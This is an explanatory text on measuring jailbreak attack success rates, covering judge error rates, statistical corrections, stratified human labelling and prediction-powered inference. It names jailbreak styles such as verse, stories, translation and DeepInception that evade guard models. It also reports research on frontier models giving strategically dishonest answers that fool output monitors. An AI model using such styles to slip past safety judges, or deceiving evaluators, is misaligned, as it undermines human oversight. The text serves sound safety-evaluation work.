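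False positives and false negatives can offset each other in the ASR, making a judge look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, a judge made 24 errors, eight false positives and 16 false negatives, but the measured rate changed by only four percentage points. An accurate ASR on one set of answers is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, or that the ASR will be accurate on a set with a different proportion of harmful answers.

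### One judge, plain answers and stories

The crossover, the true attack success rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel out, can depend heavily on the style of the output. In the storytelling experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier had a false negative rate of 12% and a false positive rate of 22% on plain answers, which gives a crossover of 65%. On stories, the rates were 36% and 14%, and the crossover falls to 28%.

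If half of the answers are harmful, the classifier reports an ASR of

$$0.88\times0.5+0.22\times0.5=55\%$$

for plain answers and

$$0.64\times0.5+0.14\times0.5=39\%$$

for stories. If only 10% are harmful, it reports about 29% and 19%. The figure for stories is thus 11 points too low in the first case and nine points too high in the second.

The table shows the same calculation for all four judges in the experiment. Each cell gives the figure for plain answers first, then for stories.

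| Judge | Crossover | Reported ASR if 10% are harmful | Reported ASR if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 65% / 28% | 29% / 19% | 55% / 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 17% / 5% | 14% / 7% | 30% / 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% / 90% | 20% / 26% | 54% / 58% |
| WildGuard | 86% / 33% | 21% / 14% | 55% / 47% |

Three of the judges would make stories look safer than equally harmful plain answers, and Llama Guard 3 would make stories look slightly more dangerous.

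These figures are rough because each error rate comes from only 50 answers. The HarmBench classifier's FNR on stories could plausibly be between 24% and 50%, and its FPR between 7% and 26%. Its crossover could be between 42% and 82% for plain answers and between 15% and 46% for stories. When half of the answers are harmful, the 16-point gap between its two reported rates has a margin of error of about 11 points. When 10% are harmful, the gap is about 10 points and the margin about 14, so the gap could be zero. These margins treat the plain answers and the stories as separate samples, but the stories are rewrites of the same answers, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

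The examples with 10% harm probably also exaggerate how much false alarms inflate the attack success rate in a typical jailbreak test. Many of the classifier's false alarms on JailbreakBench came from answers to the innocent XS-Test questions, but most harmless answers in a real test are refusals, which are easier to judge.

### How judge errors distort comparisons

If a judge has the same error rates on two styles, the reported difference between them is

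$$(1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(p_1-p_2).$$

The first factor is Youden's $J$, a standard measure of a test's quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The HarmBench classifier has a $J$ of 0.66 on plain answers, so a true difference of 30 points would appear as about 20. If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups being compared, they can shrink a difference but can't create one, and they reverse its direction only if the judge is worse than guessing.

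When a judge's error rates differ between styles, they can create a false gap in reported attack success rates, hide a real gap or reverse it. The classifier's 16-point gap between plain answers and stories with the same true rate is a false one. The classifier would also hide a real gap of 26 points, since it would report about 42% both for plain answers with a true rate of 30% and for stories with a true rate of 56%. If the true rate for stories were 50%, it would report 39%, making them look slightly safer than the plain answers when they were really 20 points worse.

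A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful systems and still report different attack success rates for them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both but reports a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge misses 10% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it misses 24% and wrongly flags 16%. As a real example, they cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

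How a model presents its answers can lower its ASR in the same way. Gao added a refusal sentence before harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged. This flipped between 39% and 88% of the verdicts from three small chat models used as judges, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. If every harmful answer began this way and the false alarms stayed the same, the ASR reported by Phi-3.5-mini, the most resistant of the three, would fall from 36% to about 25% on the full set. Adding a fictional frame around the unchanged text flipped only 1.5% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, so its errors on stories probably come from the rewritten text and not from a fictional label.

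In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the ranking of attacks depends on the judge. The paper tested the translation attack described earlier and DeepInception, which asks for a layered science-fiction story. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% and DeepInception zero. A Qwen3 model with StrongREJECT's instructions gave them 2.7% and 37.3%. The classifier may have scored DeepInception at zero because it missed harm in fiction, but there were no human labels for individual answers to confirm this.

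### Could false alarms alone explain the poetry result?

The formula also limits how much of the poetry effect judge error could explain. Bisconti and colleagues reported an ASR of 8.08% on prose requests and 43.07% on verse. Suppose that verse made no difference, so 8.08% of the answers to it were truly harmful, and that the judges caught all of them. False alarms would then have to account for the rest:

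$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{0.4307-0.0808}{1-0.0808}\approx38\%.$$

If the judges missed some of the harm, their false positive rate (FPR) would have to be even higher, up to 47% if they missed all of it. On prose, by contrast, their FPR was at most 8.08%, assuming they did better than guessing.

False alarms probably increase somewhat, because vague responses to verse are harder to judge than plain refusals. The guard models in *Who Judges the Judges?* also had a false positive rate near 40% when they scored answers to fragmented requests.

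But the results for individual models make this explanation hard to accept. Seven of the 25 models had a reported ASR below 10% on verse, which would be impossible if the judges wrongly flagged 38% of every model's harmless answers. The false alarms would have to be concentrated in the other models. One DeepSeek model's rate rose from 8.81% to 76.71%. For judge error alone to produce that rise, the judges would have had to flag about 74% of the model's harmless answers.

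The next table shows what the true rate on verse would be under less extreme assumptions.

| FPR on verse | True rate if the judges missed no harm | True rate if they missed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 54% |
| 10% | 37% | 47% |
| 20% | 29% | 38% |
| 30% | 19% | 26% |
| 38% | 8% | 12% |

With a false positive rate of 10% to 20%, the true attack success rate would be between 29% and 47%, so verse would still have a large effect. But the reported increase of 35 points could be much too high or much too low.

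Bisconti and colleagues consider their rates a likely lower bound. By the crossover rule, this is true for verse only if the judges' FNR was more than 1.3 times their FPR, which is plausible if they missed harm expressed through imagery. For prose, the FNR would have to be more than 11 times the FPR, because far more of the answers were harmless and could be flagged by mistake. Judge errors could easily have raised the rate for prose and lowered the rate for verse, in which case the true increase from prose to verse would be larger than the published one.

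### Correcting a reported rate

Rearranging the error formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$p=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and long used in epidemiology to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals. In the plain-answer example, the correction changes the reported 55% to (0.55 − 0.22)/0.66, or 50%, which is the true rate.

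This correction also accounts for harmful answers the classifier misses, which the precision correction described earlier does not. In the story example where half of the answers are harmful, the classifier's precision is 82%, so the precision correction lowers the reported 39% to 32%, further from the true 50%.

*ATTCK-R* (2026), an attack paper, shows that the full correction can raise a rate. Its reported ASR of 70.6% is above the 44% crossover for its assumed FPR of 12% and FNR of 15%, so the judge should have understated the attack's success. The paper sets up the correction properly but gives the result as about 70%, when its own numbers give 80%. Its human check found 15 false alarms on 157 harmless answers, an FPR of 9.6%, which would make the corrected rate about 81%.

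*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of a request's flagged answers is harmful, then averages over the requests, rather than multiplying the final attack success rate (ASR) by precision. For one combination of attack and target model, people labeled all 65 flagged answers, and the ASR fell from 36.7% with StrongREJECT to 11.7% with the human labels. The corrected ASR still leaves out any harmful answers that scored below the judge's threshold.

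The Rogan–Gladen correction also increases the margin of error in proportion to $1/J$, so a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 doubles it. With 50 labels per class, the corrected rate in the 50% story example has a margin of about 16 points. If only 10% of the stories were harmful, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to rule out zero. With very few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels of the relevant kind for one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates there were negative.

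If a judge misses nearly all harmful outputs, its reported ASR contains little information about the true rate and is hard to correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge flags true cases more often than false ones. Guard models may barely satisfy this assumption on acrostics, because they caught so few of the unsafe ones in *Who Judges the Judges?*. Suppose a judge catches 5% of harmful acrostics and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Its reported ASR would be 3% if none of the acrostics were harmful and 5% if all of them were.

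*Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a similar point about judges that monitor customer-service transactions. If a judge catches about a fifth of the problems, a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed false positive rate. The paper presents this only as an illustration, because it measured recall on problem types, not on individual conversation turns. It concludes more firmly that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

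Error rates measured on one style can also be wrong for another. Suppose researchers use the HarmBench classifier's error rates on plain answers to correct its reported attack success rates for stories. When the true rate is 50%, the reported rate is 39% and the corrected rate is 26%. When the true rate is 10%, the reported rate is 19% and the corrected rate is −5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake in comparisons between models. The judges graded answers as correct or incorrect instead of harmful or harmless, but the mathematics is the same. In one simulation, the judge's $J$ was 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's, and applying the same correction to both made the comparison more biased than using the raw verdicts. On real biology questions, one judge's $J$ was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and applying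 the same correction to both put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence.

Fiedler found an alternative, PPI++, more stable when judges are poor. It starts with the attack success rate from a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on the full set and its rate on that sample. The human labels must cover outputs from the model under study, so this method can't use error rates borrowed from elsewhere either.

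### Answers that only sound harmful

A forbidden bread recipe could list every ingredient but tell the reader to bake the loaf at 40 °C. If an answer counts as harmful only when it is useful in practice, flagging this one is a false alarm, but a judge that doesn't know how to bake may not be able to tell.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) made this problem prominent. It began with a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When the StrongREJECT team tried to reproduce this, the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent. The team then had five people rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak and compared their median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for seven of the judges. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, and the last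 column shows how closely the judge's ranking of jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
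| StrongREJECT fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Refusal matching overstated attack success, and so unevenly that it tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. The moderation tool understated success, missing much of the harm. The HarmBench classifier had almost no overall bias, but its scores were off by an average of 0.24 on answers that people rated at least partly harmful, so its overestimates and underestimates must have partly cancelled out.

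The team suspected that jailbreaks reduce models' capability as well as their refusals. To test this, they gave 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests. The jailbreaks that produced the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions, where there was no reason to refuse.

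The experiments are good evidence that some jailbreaks damage the quality of answers. The evidence linking this damage to willingness is weaker, because the researchers measured refusals by matching phrases. A jailbreak that turns answers into gibberish would count as producing few refusals, so part of the correlation could come from the flawed judge. The effect is not universal, since PAIR and a persuasion attack, both of which use a second model to rewrite requests, still obtained useful answers.

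Later work found the same kind of inflation without any jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested 50 unchanged requests on Llama 2, collected 100 answers to each and counted a request as a success if the judge accepted any of them. Refusal matching gave an ASR of 100%, the preference-trained classifier 80%, and Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions 50%. The researchers read the answers themselves and informally estimated an ASR of about 42%. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

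*A Coin Flip for Safety* found inflated attack success rates, and the Best-of-N attack fell from first place to last. The paper's labellers accepted instructions that would not work, so judges accepting such instructions can't explain either result.

Models can also give wrong answers strategically. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or is otherwise harmless in practice. This tendency varied unpredictably, even between models in the same family, but more capable models were better at writing such answers. The answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. Simple classifiers based on the models' internal activations detected the dishonesty reliably, but evaluators can't use them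 on a commercial model whose internals are private.

If a judge accepts these answers as harmful, its FPR will be higher for models that deceive well, and those models will look less safe than they are. Correcting the ASR may not help, because the correction relies on human labels, and an annotator without specialist knowledge could miss the same error as the judge. Calling the answer harmful is not always a mistake, though. A company that wants its models to refuse openly could reasonably count a deceptive answer as a failure, but it should not report that failure as useful help to an attacker.

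### When can two success rates be compared?

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They consider a comparison meaningful if the quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Judge errors threaten measurement validity, but a comparison can lack conceptual coherence even with a perfect judge.

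One study reported an attack success rate of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. The first attack generated 392 answers per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the second generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 392 is 98%. The 58-point difference therefore doesn't show which attack is better per attempt.

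They also sent plain requests to Llama 2 with a setting that makes its answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one of 50 answers was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88% with about as many attempts. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repeated attempts.

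*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also reports two attacks whose ranking reversed when the number of allowed answers changed. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests beat DeepInception 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 answers and DeepInception only one. With at most five answers each, DeepInception won 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

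The replies mostly refine the argument. In *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, defends counting the best of many attempts because real attackers can try repeatedly. It objects to comparing that rate with a single-attempt rate without stating the difference, and recommends publishing the number of attempts allowed, the typical number needed and the cost of each success. This is compatible with the proposal by Chouldechova and colleagues, who object to mismatched comparisons, not to repeated attempts. They also exclude red teaming that only aims to find examples of failure, since a single real case is enough for that.

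The argument has narrowed since its first version. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, a 2024 workshop paper, argued that success rates generally should not be compared across time, whereas the later paper sets out when comparisons are justified. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming, now teaches the distinction between the two conditions.

The two conditions are sufficient for learning something from a comparison, but not strictly necessary, because a judge with unknown error rates can still provide useful evidence if no plausible rates would explain the result. The poetry study comes fairly close to meeting this test. It gave each model one attempt at the prose and verse versions of the same requests, so the two rates are conceptually comparable, and false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the largest increases. Small differences deserve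 much less confidence. If one model has an ASR of 30% on requests for stories and another has 35%, a modest difference in how often the judge misses harm in their stories could reverse the order.

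## How should people check a judge on unusual outputs?

Error rates measured on plain answers can be badly wrong for poems or ciphers, so people have to label a sample of the unusual answers too. A good check estimates the judge's mistakes separately for each *stratum*, a subgroup of outputs such as one style or one judge verdict. It has seven steps:

1. Fix the definition of harm, the judge's cutoff and the version of the request that annotators will see.
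2. Sort every output by its form (plain, stylized, figurative or encoded) and by the judge's verdict. If the budget allows, also sort by target model and type of hazard.
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum, including the outputs that the judge called safe.
4. Have at least two people label each sampled output without seeing the judge's verdict.
5. Settle disagreements, but keep the original labels.
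6. Weight each stratum's results by its share of all the outputs.
7. Report the false negative rate (FNR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the agreement between annotators for each form of output, with margins of error.

### Why people must read answers judged safe

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. People label 200 of the flagged outputs and 200 of the rest, and find 160 harmful outputs in the first sample and four in the second.

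| Judge's verdict | All outputs | Labelled | Harmful | Share harmful | Estimated harmful in full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 800 |
| Safe | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |

The full set therefore contains about 980 harmful outputs, so the true attack success rate (ASR) is 9.8%. The judge missed about 180 of them, so its FNR is about 18%. It also wrongly flagged 200 of the roughly 9,020 harmless outputs, so its FPR is about 2%.

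Pooling the 400 labels would give misleading figures, because people read one in five of the outputs the judge flagged but only one in 45 of the others. They found 164 harmful outputs among the 400, so the pooled harm rate would be 41%. The judge missed four of those 164, so the pooled FNR would be 2.4%, which makes the judge look far better than it is. Reweighting fixes this by counting each labelled output as five if the judge flagged it and as 45 if it did not.

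If people had labelled only the outputs the judge flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they would have learned its precision (80%) but would not have found the 180 harmful outputs it missed.

The estimate of 180 is rough because it comes from four outputs. The true share of harmful outputs among those judged safe could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which would put the FNR between about 6% and 36%. Even if people had found no harmful outputs, the true share could still have been as high as about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Here that is 1.5%, which would mean 135 missed outputs and an FNR of 14%.

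The best way to divide the labels depends on which estimate matters most. The table gives approximate margins of error, in percentage points, for four ways to divide 400 labels in this example.

| Labels | ASR | Precision | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 drawn at random from all outputs | ±2.9 | ±12 | ±12 |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | ±1.8 | ±6 | ±15 |
| 40 flagged, 360 unflagged | ±1.8 | ±12 | ±11 |
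| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | ±1.6 | ±8 | ±12 |

The last split is a reasonable compromise and comes close to *Neyman allocation*, a standard rule that gives more labels to strata that are large or have mixed outcomes. If a stratum has $N_h$ outputs and a share $p_h$ of them is harmful, its number of labels should be proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. This expression equals 400 for the flagged outputs and 1,260 for the others, so the others should get about three times as many labels.

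Researchers don't know $p_h$ in advance, and using the judge's confidence to guess it can backfire. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on data that people had already labelled in full, so they could compare each estimate with the true figure. The labels recorded which of two answers people preferred and whether an answer's cited evidence supported it, not whether an answer was harmful. One allocation rule gave fewer labels to strata where the judge seemed certain. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true figure) for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, but raised it by 72% for another. The judge gave answers in that system's top stratum scores of almost 1, so the rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to five, but people approved only 77% of the answers there.

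A guard model that classifies harmful acrostics as safe with high confidence could cause the same problem. As a simpler starting point, Liu and colleagues recommend grouping outputs by judge score, labeling the same proportion of each group and weighting the results by group size. Sampling without these groups gave errors 7% to 62% larger on the preference data and more than twice as large for some of the question-answering systems.

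### Choosing strata

An overall FNR can hide a much higher FNR on one kind of output. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the example are poems, the 18% could come from an FNR of 10% on prose (84 misses out of 820 harmful answers) and 60% on poems (96 out of 160). Readers need both figures, because an attack that produces more poems would make the judge much less reliable.

The strata should be based on the output's form, not the request's, since a request in verse often gets an answer in plain prose. A program or language model can do the sorting, but it has to sort every output, including those nobody will label, because the weights depend on the size of each stratum. Sorting mistakes don't bias the overall estimate as long as the same fixed rule applies to every output. They do make the results for each form less accurate, so annotators should also record what form they think each sampled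 output takes.

Splitting a sample by too many categories at once leaves very few outputs in each combination. For example, the 600 outputs in the poetry study's human check would leave just one for each combination of model, hazard and prompt type. The next table shows what such a sample could reveal about the 300 responses to verse, assuming that 43% are harmful and the judges' FNR is 36%.

| Breakdown of verse responses | Responses per group | Harmful per group | Margin on the FNR |
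|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 129 | ±8 points |
| By hazard | 25 | about 11 | ±28 points |
| By model | 12 | about 5 | ±42 points |
| By model and hazard | 1 | 0 or 1 | No usable estimate |

The sample could be used to estimate one error rate for verse and one for prose, but not to compare 25 models. With a limited budget, it is better to stratify the sample only by combinations of the output's form and the judge's verdict, and to spread it evenly over models and hazards without reporting a separate error rate for each model or hazard.

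The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Liu and colleagues had 100 labels to use on one dataset. When they divided each task group into ten score bands, they got 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels. The error was smaller with five bands per group. Liu and colleagues suggest using five to ten bands, or fewer when labels are scarce.

### How many harmful answers are enough?

The FNR's margin of error depends on the number of harmful answers in the sample, not on the total number of labels. For a margin of $m$, the approximate number of harmful answers needed is

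$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times\mathrm{FNR}\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{m^2}.$$

Eiras and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of 50 harmful stories. A sample that small leaves a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and narrowing it to five points would take about 350 harmful stories. If only one story in ten is harmful, people would have to read about 3,500 randomly chosen stories to find that many.

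Researchers could find harmful answers with less work. They could run a second judge on the outputs the first called safe, then sample more heavily from those it flags. They would still have to sample the outputs both judges called safe, because two judges can easily miss the same metaphor. They could also write harmful stories themselves or have a model rewrite known harmful answers as stories, as Eiras and colleagues did. This gives a direct estimate of the FNR on those stories, but the judge may do better or worse on stories that target models write under attack.

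Answers to the same request also tend to resemble each other. 350 harmful stories from 20 requests therefore give researchers less information than 350 stories from different requests, and the formula above would underestimate the margin. Researchers can either sample one answer per request or calculate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole requests along with all their answers.

Researchers should fix the number of labels per stratum in advance, because ordinary margins of error don't account for labeling more poems after the first few reveal mistakes. When Liu and colleagues used early labels to decide where to collect the rest and then pooled all the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true figure only 75% to 91% of the time.

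### Labelling without seeing the verdict

An annotator who knows that a judge has called a poem safe may look less carefully for a second meaning. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of tension in stories, used a good procedure for avoiding this. A model predicted how each story would end, and a judge decided whether the prediction matched the real continuation. Each of 600 predictions, in shuffled order, then went to two of three annotators, who labelled it without seeing the judge's verdict, which model had written the story, or how that model had been prompted.

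Harm studies should do the same and also decide how much of the request to show annotators. Seeing the plain request can lead annotators, like judges, to fill in details that a vague poem leaves out. A two-step form could reduce this risk by having annotators write down what the poem tells the reader to do before they see the request and choose a label. If a reader finds baking instructions in "white dust and water" only after learning that someone asked for bread, the poem probably conveys little on its own.

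After the blind stage, annotators can discuss their disagreements, as three experts did in *Who Judges the Judges?* Researchers should calculate human agreement from the labels given before the discussion, since people will agree more afterwards. A brief written reason for each label also helps. In *Spoiler Alert*, one annotator often differed from the others when rating whole stories, and the comments showed a different but defensible reading. If annotators still disagree after discussion, it is better to label the output "disputed" than to force a vote.

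### Who can label a poem or a cipher?

Annotators need to understand the form they are labelling. The annotators in *Spoiler Alert* were humanities scholars, and anyone labelling a Chinese acrostic should be fluent in Chinese. Researchers can test potential annotators on harmless texts with known meanings, such as the bread poem, before showing them anything dangerous. Someone who cannot work out the recipe is unlikely to judge reliably whether an allegory contains instructions.

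For encoded outputs, annotators should see the original beside the decoded text. Where possible, an exact decoding program should produce the decoded text. Annotators also need the separate "confused" label, described earlier, to mark gibberish.

When harm means practical usefulness, a domain expert also has to check technical answers for errors like the 40 °C oven. A skilled reader can first restate the answer literally, but the expert should assess both the restatement and the original, since the restatement may add or lose details.

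Labeling is slow. If each label takes five minutes, labeling 400 poems twice will take about 67 hours. The annotators in *Spoiler Alert* reported that comparing predictions with long continuations was very demanding. They had one round of training examples and about a week to label 400 predictions each. Sui and colleagues expect more training would have improved agreement.

Annotators also need protection from the material. A cipher or a gentle-sounding story can hide violent or abusive content, so researchers should warn annotators about possible topics before they start. They should also let annotators skip topics without penalty, limit the hours spent on disturbing material and offer counselling. If many people skip one topic, the researchers should recruit others to label it, because leaving it out would bias the results. Researchers should store answers with dangerous technical detail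 securely and give access only to the annotators who must assess them.

### Reading judge agreement beside human agreement

A low kappa between a judge and people may mean that the judge is poor or that the task is unclear. The agreement among the people themselves, measured in the same stratum, helps to distinguish the two. *Spoiler Alert* reports both figures:

| Stratum | Judge and people | People with each other |
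|---|---|---|
| Early in the story | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Middle | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Late | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Short stories | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Long stories | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Late in the story, people agreed with each other fairly well but the judge did not agree with them, which suggests a real weakness in the judge. In the middle, people barely agreed with each other, so any label there is an unreliable standard for checking a judge.

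Sui and colleagues calculated the judge's kappa only on the 423 predictions where both annotators gave the same label, but calculated human agreement on all 600. Removing the disputed cases made the judge's task easier, so its higher score in the middle does not mean that it read the stories better than people did. On those 423 predictions, the judge's kappa was 0.36, close to the 0.40 between people. When the researchers compared the judge with each annotator on everything that person had labelled, its average kappa was only 0.26.

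The table's smaller differences may also be due to chance. The judge's kappa for the middle of stories is based on 99 predictions, which gives it a margin of error of almost 0.2. The true margin is probably wider, because all the predictions came from six stories.

If the same pattern appeared in harm labels for verse, the remedy would depend on both kappas. A human kappa of 0.7 and a judge kappa of 0.2 would justify changing the judge or its prompt. If both were 0.2, a better judge would help little until researchers clarified the definition of harm or found annotators who understood the poems. Researchers should also compare the judge with individual annotators on all the sampled outputs, including disputed ones, so that both kappas cover the same material.

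Choosing only clear cases can also inflate human agreement. In a separate task, five annotators rated the tension of six whole stories and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. The researchers had chosen those stories to range from very predictable to very unpredictable, which makes high agreement easier.

*Spoiler Alert* also shows how reweighting can change a comparison. The sample contained 300 predictions that the judge had accepted and 300 that it had rejected, so its raw totals did not reflect the full set. By the judge's verdicts, predictions failed slightly more often for stories written with a special planning method (69%) than for ordinary ones (67%). When the researchers applied the human labels and weighted them to match the full set, the order reversed, with rates of 58% and 67%. They present this as a warning rather than a finding because the results for individual stories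 varied by up to 24 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

PPI++, the alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier, is a version of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). For a success rate, the general formula is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}}-\bar s_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled sample that people found harmful, and $\bar s$ is the share the judge flagged, first in the full set and then in the sample. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. It is 1 in basic PPI and is chosen in PPI++ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

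Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen outputs from the earlier example and find 46 harmful (11.5%). The judge flagged 12% of this sample but only 10% of the full set, so the sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious outputs. Basic PPI lowers the estimate to 11.5% + (10% − 12%), or 9.5%. With this judge's error rates, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.78, which gives 9.9%. The adjustment reduces the margin of error from about 2.9 points to 1.8.

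The gain depends on how well the judge separates harmful from harmless outputs. Fiedler shows that the best $\lambda$ approaches zero as the judge gets closer to guessing, so the estimate relies almost entirely on human labels. The judge in the earlier example catches 5% of harmful acrostics and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If half the acrostics are harmful, its verdicts would reduce the variance of the estimate by less than 1%. PPI++ would do little harm, but researchers would need about as many human labels as if they had no judge.

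A judge may be good at prose and useless on acrostics, so a single $\lambda$ can be a poor fit for both. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, solve this by making a separate adjustment in each stratum:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}=\sum_k w_k\left[\bar y_k+\lambda_k\,(\bar s_{k,\text{all}}-\bar s_{k,\text{sample}})\right],$$

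where $w_k$ is the stratum's share of all outputs. Prose could have a $\lambda$ near 0.8 and acrostics one near zero. They prove that, for averages such as a success rate and with large enough samples, stratifying gives an estimate at least as precise as ordinary PPI++.

PPI helps less when the sample is already stratified by the judge's verdict. If the judge returns only "safe" or "unsafe", every output in a stratum has the same judge score, so the term in brackets is zero and PPI gives the same estimate as simple reweighting. PPI can help slightly more if the judge returns a finer score, but when Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten score bands, even the best possible linear adjustment reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Researchers who can still choose their sample should therefore start by stratifying and reweighting. PPI is most useful when they already have labels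 from a random sample and can't collect more.

Most versions of PPI, like ordinary margins of error, assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier labels, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Some recent extensions let researchers choose what to label as results come in, but these need their own formulas for the margin of error.

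### What to report

Recent guidance on automated judges recommends reporting much more than a single agreement figure. Fiedler recommends stating whether a result comes from raw or corrected verdicts, where the human labels came from, how many labels there were, and what kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. Reports should also give the judge's false negative rate (FNR), false positive rate (FPR), and Youden's $J$ (1 − FNR − FPR), each with an interval.

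The interval matters because a corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The test includes a limited number of outputs, and people have labelled only some of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate variance for the Rogan–Gladen correction that includes both:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{m_1}\right].$$

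In this formula, $r$ is the reported ASR on $n$ outputs, $p$ is the corrected ASR, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people labelled. When 10% of outputs are harmful, the FPR term has a weight of 0.81 and the FNR term a weight of 0.01. Labelling harmless outputs then narrows the interval around the ASR the most, although measuring the FNR itself requires labelling many harmful ones. Labels sampled by judge verdict need reweighting before the formula applies to them.

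The paper also shows that the correction can remain unbiased when the mix of harmful and harmless outputs changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates often change with style. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the difference in $J$ between the models being compared, and researchers can do the same for styles. They should always report the two error rates alongside $J$, because very different errors can produce the same $J$. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge has a $J$ of 0.6 on both systems but reports different success rates for them.

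When two models' results are close, finding no clear difference in $J$ is not enough to justify correcting both with the same error rates. On mathematics questions in Fiedler's tests, two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero. With one judge, correcting both models with the same error rates produced a gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6 points that excluded the true difference. PPI++, using labels from each model separately, gave a gap of 0.9 points, also in the wrong direction, but with an interval that included zero.

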